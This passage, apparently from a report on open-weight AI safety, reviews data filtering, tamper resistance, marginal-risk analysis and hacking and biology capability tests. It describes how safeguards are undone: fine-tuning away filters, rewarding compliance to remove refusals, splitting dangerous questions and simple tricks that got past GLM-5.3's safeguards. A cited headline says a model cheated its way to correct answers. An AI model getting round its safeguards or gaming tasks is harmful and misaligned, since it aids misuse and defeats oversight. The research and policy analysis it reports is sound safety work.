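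The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They tested the models with a public set of questions that stand in for weapons knowledge but aren't dangerous themselves. Always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%, so the team discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder form of the test, where the models never saw the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects.

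O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the subjects removed from their training data. The models still resisted the attack, which used more than ten times as much fine-tuning as defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, did not affect the filtered models.

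The filtered models failed when the prompt supplied the information they lacked. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given each question with its summary. An agent with a search tool could look up such information itself. Models with circuit breaking resisted this kind of prompting, and combining circuit breaking with filtering gave better protection than either alone, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

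How much this weakness matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the information could also read it without the model's help. But Casper and colleagues argue that human experts find better answers on the web than novices do, so a model that knows the subject may also search better than one that doesn't. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this in large models.

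O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter costs under 100 dollars if the attacker already has suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues hope that such text will be hard to obtain. The harmless questions and documents they used cost more than 200,000 dollars to produce, and a collection of dangerous material might take rarer expertise. They admit that nobody knows how good the collection would have to be.

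### How filtering fared in 2026

Several teams have since tested filtering on other subjects and tried to improve it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had discarded entire documents. Models can learn a lot from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. A filter that works only on whole pages would either miss such phrases or discard a lot of good English.

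Rathi and Radford also used medicine as a stand-in, with models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Token filtering left their largest model only as capable in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was about a thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. Token filtering held up ten times as well against adversarial fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one, despite a common worry that a model lacking knowledge of a subject can't learn to refuse questions about it.

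Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with training against the unwanted subject, medicine. After every fifty ordinary training steps on the filtered text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. A model with about a billion weights then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an ordinary one, more than 20 times as many as after filtering alone. The advantage was only about threefold in their smallest model, so the method may work even better in larger ones. It also made the models somewhat worse at biology, which overlaps with medicine. But 2 million tokens is only about as much text as twenty novels, so the method would hardly slow an attacker with access to a medical library.

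These figures aren't comparable with O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million tokens, because Glarou and Jaggi tested whether a model could predict medical text as well as an ordinary model, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer questions about biological threats. But a filter can set a larger model back further without being harder to undo. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the number of tokens needed to recover after filtering alone did not rise with model size. It was 130,000 for the smallest model and 100,000 for the largest.

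Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied protein language models, which are closer to the real concern. These models learn from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot's model learns from sentences, and biologists use them to make predictions such as what a mutation will do. Developers usually publish the weights, and some leave viruses out of the training data as a precaution. The team trained models with up to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely unchanged, and the effect grew with model size. But the team could restore the largest model's lost performance with 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, for 47 to 79 dollars.

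The cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become an obstacle for much larger ones. The more serious difficulty is that most viral protein sequences are public, which removes the obstacle O'Brien and colleagues were relying on. Maiwald and colleagues recommend controlling access to the data or the models as well. Their results give this some support, since their models had to see data from a particular family of viruses to predict its proteins well and didn't readily generalise from other families. They caution that they measured how well the models predict viral proteins, not how much the models would help somebody cause harm.

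*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) challenges the original result. Some changes to a model's weights cancel one another out, so the model gives exactly the same answers but learns faster or slower when trained further. Rosati and colleagues made a change of this sort, which took little compute, to O'Brien and colleagues' published models and then fine-tuned them on questions about biological threats.

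After 293 steps, the changed filtered model answered 69.3% of its training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model as published. Rosati and colleagues also made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, without removing any documents. They suggest that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance of its own.

The figures from Rosati and colleagues support a weaker conclusion. On questions the models had not trained on, the unfiltered model still scored higher than the changed filtered one, 60.0% to 54.0%, and each figure is an average of only three runs. The attack was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study, and they limit their conclusion to these runs. The result is still a problem for anyone who wants to certify a model as safe to release. They prove that measuring how much information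 about a subject remains in a model can't by itself guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it. As an extreme case, they construct a model that contains no information about a task and learns it in one step.

Filtering remains the best of these defences on the evidence so far. It reliably produces models that lack the dangerous knowledge at release, which should stop ordinary users who can't fine-tune and have no altered copy to download. It does much less against a skilled developer who has the missing material and can then share an altered copy with everyone else.

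### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list sixteen open problems, and several concern which harms filtering can prevent. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science, where a model needs precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. It works poorly for behaviors such as rudeness or complying with harmful requests, which don't depend on particular facts. It has also been unreliable for narrow scientific topics, and one test found that the filtering in OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective.

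Computer hacking may be the hardest case, because attackers and defenders need the same skills. Z.AI reports in the model card for GLM-5.3 that the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected as it extended the later stages of training. The base model had not changed, so stricter filtering of the data used in the first stage would not have prevented that growth. Casper and colleagues also ask whether dangerous abilities can arise from data that every filter would pass as harmless, and whether filters can handle the many languages of the web.

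They leave open whether the trouble with safeguards added after training lies in today's methods or in the whole approach, since there may be fundamental limits to how deeply such methods can remove knowledge. They suggested, among other things, using tamper-resistance methods during the main stage of training, which is close to what Glarou and Jaggi later did. Tse and colleagues mention a related idea, in which the developer trains the network so that a dangerous ability sits in a separate module and withholds that module at release. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. No tamper-resistant safeguard yet stops a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it.

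Most studies of tamper resistance look at fine-tuning, but people can also merge a model with another, compress it, or train a new model on its answers, and researchers have not tested the defences against all of these methods. Other proposals would let the developer keep some control, for example by tying the model to approved hardware or encrypting it. But existing systems for running encrypted models are practical only for models with up to tens of millions of weights, while the leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions or more.

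Developers report very little about safeguards. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of the ten most-downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, one from each organisation. Six developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, two of them in no more than three sentences. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what its model could do after deliberate tampering. Developers may do more than they report. But Casper and colleagues see little commercial incentive to build durable safeguards, and they are unsure whether anyone can build enough resistance to tampering to matter, since even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

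## How is the risk that a release adds measured?

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. A fraudster who wants a convincing email can already copy one from the web or ask a closed chatbot for a polite payment reminder. If an open-weight model writes the same email, its release adds only the frauds that would not have happened otherwise. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a method for assessing misuse around this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The 25 authors include employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models, although researchers at Princeton and Stanford led the work.

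### Six steps for one kind of misuse

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from computer security, where defenders work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

1. **The threat.** Name the misuse, the way somebody would carry it out, and the people who might try. A lone hacker has different methods and resources from a state agency.
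2. **The existing risk.** Describe how much of this harm people can already do without open models.
3. **The existing defences.** List what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. **Evidence of added risk.** Show what open models add to the existing risk, given those defences. A spam filter may catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it.
5. **The ease of new defences.** Estimate how well people could respond with new defences or better versions of old ones, including defences that use the same models.
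6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion depends on, such as a forecast of how quickly models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two cases and got opposite answers. One was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made these with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. Open image generators still added a lot of risk, because users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and anyone could then use the fine-tuned model without skill. Developers of closed models can block such requests, but users of an open model can easily get round its safeguards. Many open image generators run on a phone or laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop their spread. They recommended acting against the models fine-tuned for this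 purpose and the sites that distribute the images.

The other case was the automated search for flaws in software. Attackers and defenders already had good tools for this. Closed models offered less protection than one might expect, because a developer can't easily tell an attacker's request from a security engineer's. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for such searches, and they judged the marginal risk to be low.

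That verdict depended on their assumptions, stated at the sixth step, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that the balance may favour attackers, at least in the short term. Anyone who quotes the 2024 verdict today should therefore redo the analysis first.

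Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. In biology, for example, researchers had shown that language models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was already on the web. An incomplete study may still be correct in what it reports, but it doesn't establish that open models add risk or that they are safe.

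The method's inventors admit that it has limits. It doesn't weigh the risk of a release against the benefits, so it can't settle whether to release a model. It can't cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of, and the inventors left out scenarios in which an AI system itself takes control.

### How the baseline changes the answer

The fourth step requires a baseline, which is the situation the analyst compares the release with. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a crime, and 1% succeed with existing tools, 1.2% with a closed model and its safeguards, and 1.5% with a new open-weight model. In the last row of the table, somebody has already released an equally capable open model.

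| Baseline | Successes at baseline | Successes with the new open model | Added successes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools | 10 | 15 | 5 | 50% |
| Safeguarded closed model | 12 | 15 | 3 | 25% |
| Equally capable open model | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0% |

An advocate of restriction and the developer could truthfully report different results, a 50% increase and no increase. The comparison with existing tools shows how much AI has changed the crime. A company deciding between publishing its weights and selling access needs the comparison with the closed model. The last comparison shows whether withholding this model would prevent anything.

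The result also depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn analysts not to assume they work well. If enough people used clever phrasing to get past the safeguards and raise the closed model's figure to 1.4%, the open model would add one success instead of three.

In a recent test reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found the open-weight GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the closed Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. The measured difference between the two models therefore depends on whether one compares their ability or the help a stranger gets by simply asking.

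Success rates also leave out the number of attempts. If free and private access led another 1,000 people to try the invented crime, there would be 30 successes with the open model, three times the original number. The harm from each success matters too, since five more epidemics would do far more harm than five more stolen wallets.

An average can also hide whom the model helps. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people are novices who never succeed, and the other 100 have training and succeed 10% of the time. If the open model raises the trained group's rate to 15% and does nothing for the novices, the overall rate rises from 1% to 1.5%. A researcher who tested only novices would find no added risk. Zhang argues that evaluators too often leave such assumptions unstated, and wants them to specify the attackers' technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing.

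Differences this small are also hard to detect. A trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 23,000 in each group for a rise from 1.2% to 1.5%. Nobody could ethically run either trial with a real weapon, so researchers mostly rely on written questions, practice tasks and small trials with harmless substitutes.

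### The American advice to monitor

NTIA put marginal risk at the centre of its 2024 report on open-weight models, which a presidential order had required. The report set three conditions for a risk to count as marginal. First, the risk from a capable open-weight model had to be greater than the risk from a comparable closed one. Second, it had to be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or AI models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Third, it had to come from future releases and add to the risk from what people could already download. In the invented example, a model that only matched an existing open one would fail the third condition.

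NTIA looked to future releases because a restriction can do little about weights that are already public. But researchers mostly study models that are already out, and their results give a baseline but don't show what the next model will add. NTIA recognized that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore arrive only after the dangerous model has been released.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the report concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor them and respond as their abilities grew. People who cite the report in favour of openness tend to leave out the second part, but the advice not to restrict makes sense only if somebody is monitoring the models.

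President Trump has since rescinded the order behind the report. By August 2026 his administration had a voluntary safety review for AI models, though little about it is public. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that it apparently excludes open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated a ban on open weights that summer and decided against it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, complained in September that what to do about these models had received surprisingly little attention. So the United States has followed NTIA's advice not to restrict open weights, but its new review seems to exclude the models NTIA wanted the government to monitor.

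### Small increases that compound

One objection to NTIA's condition about future releases is that small increases in risk can compound. Suppose ten developers each release a model in turn, and each release raises the risk by 10% from its previous level. Each developer compares its model with the previous one and honestly reports a small increase. No single release looks alarming, but together the ten multiply the original risk by 1.1^10, or about 2.6. In the invented example, successes per 1,000 attempts would rise from 10 to about 26.

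Tse and colleagues give the same warning in their framework for open-weight developers. NTIA also said that the existence of equally unsafe models is not reason enough to release an unsafe model, although NTIA's own conditions can make such a release look harmless.

The best reply is that defences also improve, which is why the six steps include new defences. If defenders removed about 9% of the risk after each release, they would cancel each 10% increase. If they removed only 5% each time, the risk after ten releases would still be about 1.55 times the original. Tse and colleagues argue that whether a model is acceptable may depend on "societal resilience", a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They add that open models can strengthen defences, provided that defenders move faster than attackers.

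This reply works only where someone shows that defences are keeping up. It is easier to believe that they are for software flaws than for a virus without a vaccine.

Developers can also guard against the problem by measuring risk against two baselines, the level just before their own release and the level before the first release. Against the earlier baseline, the tenth developer would report an increase of about 160% instead of 10%. The 160% shows how far the risk has grown overall, while the 10% shows the increase this developer could prevent by holding back. Tse and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the cumulative trend, which would at least reveal the larger number.

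### Testing the worst case

All these comparisons require an estimate of what the new model can do when someone misuses it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models usually reported how often the model refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates describe the model as released, but someone who means harm can retrain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore says that a worst-case assessment must cover the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

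In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI estimated this risk for the larger gpt-oss model. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, suitable data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build an equal model from scratch. They then played the attacker by retraining the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

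To remove gpt-oss's refusals, the researchers rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning they could keep its general abilities intact. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it questions from public and private collections. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, so they had OpenAI's o3 insert errors into real instructions and trained gpt-oss to find them.

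For hacking, they trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a computer terminal with security tools and could browse the web, except sites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test, which also included simulated computer networks in which an attacker has to chain many steps.

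They compared the results with those of three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a closed model. Where they could, they also used human experts' scores.

The biology training made a clear difference. On one set of long written questions about creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model passed the experts' approximate score of 20%. On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It also fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

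The hacking training achieved very little. Scores on the professional puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no model got through the simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching a private copy of software for flaws might accept that many tries, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would attract attention.

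They concluded that the release might slightly increase biological capability without substantially advancing what open models could do. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### What the gpt-oss study cannot show

Wallace and colleagues retrained only their own model, gpt-oss. The rival open models would probably also have improved with retraining, so the study may overstate gpt-oss's lead over them and therefore the risk that its release adds.

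The comparison with o3 may instead understate the added risk. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public can't get. They chose it to represent what someone might extract from the ordinary o3 with clever prompts or by splitting a dangerous question into innocent parts. If those tricks work badly, the public gets much less from o3 than the researchers assumed, and an open model of similar ability adds more risk. The comparison does show that gpt-oss was less able than a model that OpenAI had already placed below its "High" danger level.

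The "worst case" is also not a true upper limit, so a weak result from one team's retraining gives little assurance that another team would do no better. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data and no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The code they used around the model was simple, and they did not try putting back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They doubted that adding biology texts would bring quick gains, because o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained on about twice as much biology data, did no better. In hacking, though, GLM-5.3 later scored much higher entirely because of further training.

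The biology tests also consisted mostly of harmless questions that stand in for difficult steps, and a good score on them doesn't prove that a novice could do the laboratory work. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve what METR published, and OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 suggestions. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR's tally is eight. The changes were useful. For instance, OpenAI corrected a version of the laboratory-instructions test that had overestimated performance, and separated failures due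 to refusal from failures due to lack of ability.

METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the published scores justify the conclusion.

METR also pointed to a scenario outside the scope of the study. A biology start-up with a bigger budget than the study's imagined attacker might heavily retrain gpt-oss for legitimate work and publish the new weights. An attacker could then build on those weights without paying for the expensive part of the work.

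### How rarely developers do this

The gpt-oss study had gaps, but most developers attempt much less. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, reviewed evaluation practices for 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It used four criteria for "proportional evaluation" (PE1 to PE4), designed for the particular risks of open weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

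Paskov and colleagues trace the problem to evaluation methods designed largely for closed models. The developer of a closed model can reasonably test it with the filters on, because users can't turn them off. The same test of a downloadable model doesn't account for changes people might make after downloading it.

Stephen Casper, one of the RAND authors, described other obstacles in a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. He said there was a big gap in adopting attacks on a model's weights as tests. He added that the field had not settled which tests were best and lacked shared benchmarks and infrastructure.

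Casper and colleagues mention that computing costs make it particularly difficult to test thousands of models. Cost is a fair excuse for not repeating OpenAI's whole study, with its imagined budget of over a million dollars, but not for leaving out the basic version, since removing a model's refusals is cheap.

Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing, with outside audits, for open models more capable than the best closed ones, and would accept simplified tests for models well below that level. A developer still has to measure a model's abilities to know which tests apply, and should measure them again after a material change to the model's training or tools.

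## How close are open models to the most dangerous capabilities?

The best open-weight models can do roughly what the best closed models could do a few months earlier. This delay, called the capability lag, affects marginal risk because a release adds the most risk when it gives the public an ability that was previously available only through a service with safeguards. Researchers have measured the lag fairly well for general ability and for hacking, but much less well for biology.

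### The lag in general ability

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models using an index that scores old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score and the release of the open model's weights. DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, was only 64 days behind.

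By 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the leading open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days only because 29 days had passed. The lag is therefore shortest when measured on a model's release day. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real lag longer.

The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, against 92.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 41.7% against 80.1%. The public questions hardly separate strong models because nearly all of them now do well, and the answers can also end up in training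 data. Across all its tests, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

### The British study of hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models on two kinds of test.

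The first kind consists of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, breaking into a website or defeating weak encryption. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst. Another 25 require about one to three years of experience, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

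GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack by itself. The range called "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

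GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. UK AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

From these results, UK AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on long attacks.

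Open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could buy 44 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. But that comparison leaves out every task that V4-Pro sometimes failed, and on those tasks low prices help only if one of the extra attempts succeeds.

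UK AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It treats the network results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has only a few ranges. The ranges also had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI also warned that it couldn't predict from the study whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026.

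### Kimi K3

The next leading open-weight model, Kimi K3, did not match those jumps. Later in July, the British and American institutes published their joint test of it, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The test relied mainly on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack. The model earns credit for each of 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes.

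Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on the benchmark, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The benchmark gives partial credit, so this score does not mean that a third of K3's exploits worked. K3 did not reach the final milestone, full control, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20.

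On the 32-step network, K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

With one success in ten runs, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65), though on a real network the failed attempts might alert the defenders. TechInformed points out that the completed run shows K3 could finish the attack under test conditions, not how reliably it could attack real companies.

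The institutes turned off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers can't do this, so the gap between K3 and what they can get from an American model is smaller than these scores suggest. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had scored zero on these scenarios. Closed models first succeeded in early 2026. K3 solved none of the tasks in Irregular's hardest set, which require finding new flaws in real software. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with security knowledge than with keeping a long operation going after setbacks.

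### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and held back the weights for two weeks for more safety work. The model card *GLM-5.3* compares it with other models on three hacking benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: milestones towards a full exploit | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
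| ExploitGym: tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best closed models at finding flaws but was still far behind at exploiting them. Even so, its ExploitBench score was within three points of the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about four months earlier. That small gap means little, because the two testers used different settings and CAISI reported only 21.4% for GLM-5.2 in July.

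The improvement was faster than Z.AI had expected. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

Several outsiders have since tested GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reports that the model can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and sells closed models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But Irregular, which had also tested K3, got its best result yet for an open-weight model from GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*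 (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once and refused none.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many hacking benchmarks into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models on that index, a longer gap than the four months that ExploitBench alone suggests.

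The newest British test, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), used three new ranges with stronger security measures than the old ones. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June 2026, five months before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. Neither completed the hardest range. UK AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held since July while open-weight models had become more capable. Open-weight models therefore took until the autumn to follow the jumps of April.

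Even if open models stay the same number of months behind closed ones, the gap in ability can grow. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, closed models with a lead of 4 to 7 months can handle tasks 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as open models can. If the length doubled every four months, the same lead would let closed models handle tasks 2 to 3.4 times as long.

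### Distillation

Developers can shorten the lag through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. They send a stronger model many questions and tasks, collect its answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. This can cost far less than developing the same skills independently.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot in a social media post of building Kimi K3 this way from Anthropic's Fable (Stan, 2026, *White House*). He also wrote that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that the answer was to embrace Chinese AI, not to ban it. His reply leaves open whether Moonshot did what Kratsios described.

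The Decoder suggests that distillation would explain why K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn from plenty of general knowledge and ordinary programming but few sophisticated attacks. If this is right, filters against misuse of a closed model also keep competitors from copying its most dangerous skills.

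The explanation is plausible, but the test scores can't confirm it. K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot had put little effort into training it to hack. Chinese open-weight models also don't always do worse at hacking than at other tasks. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as equal to a four-month-old closed model at hacking, but to a six-month-old one overall. And filters on closed models can keep dangerous skills out of open models only until an open developer trains for those skills directly, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

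### Biology

In biology, the most informative results come from closed models. UK AISI's trends report includes a test with more than 280 open-ended questions about experiments, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. Biologists with doctorates scored 38%, and the best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. Models were also up to 90% better than experts at suggesting what had gone wrong in an experiment. They did worse at designing plasmids, the rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the right pieces of DNA online but often joined them in the wrong order.

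UK AISI also tested whether models help people without scientific training write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. One group used leading models, and another used only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The success rate was higher by a smaller factor. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 34% of the AI group did.

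This is real help with planning, but the participants only had to write instructions. Following them also takes materials, equipment, practical skill and the ability to notice when a step has failed. UK AISI tested some AI-written instructions in a laboratory and found that they could work, but this doesn't show that a novice could carry them out. It also studies how well people who use models perform laboratory work, and said it hoped to publish more of those results.

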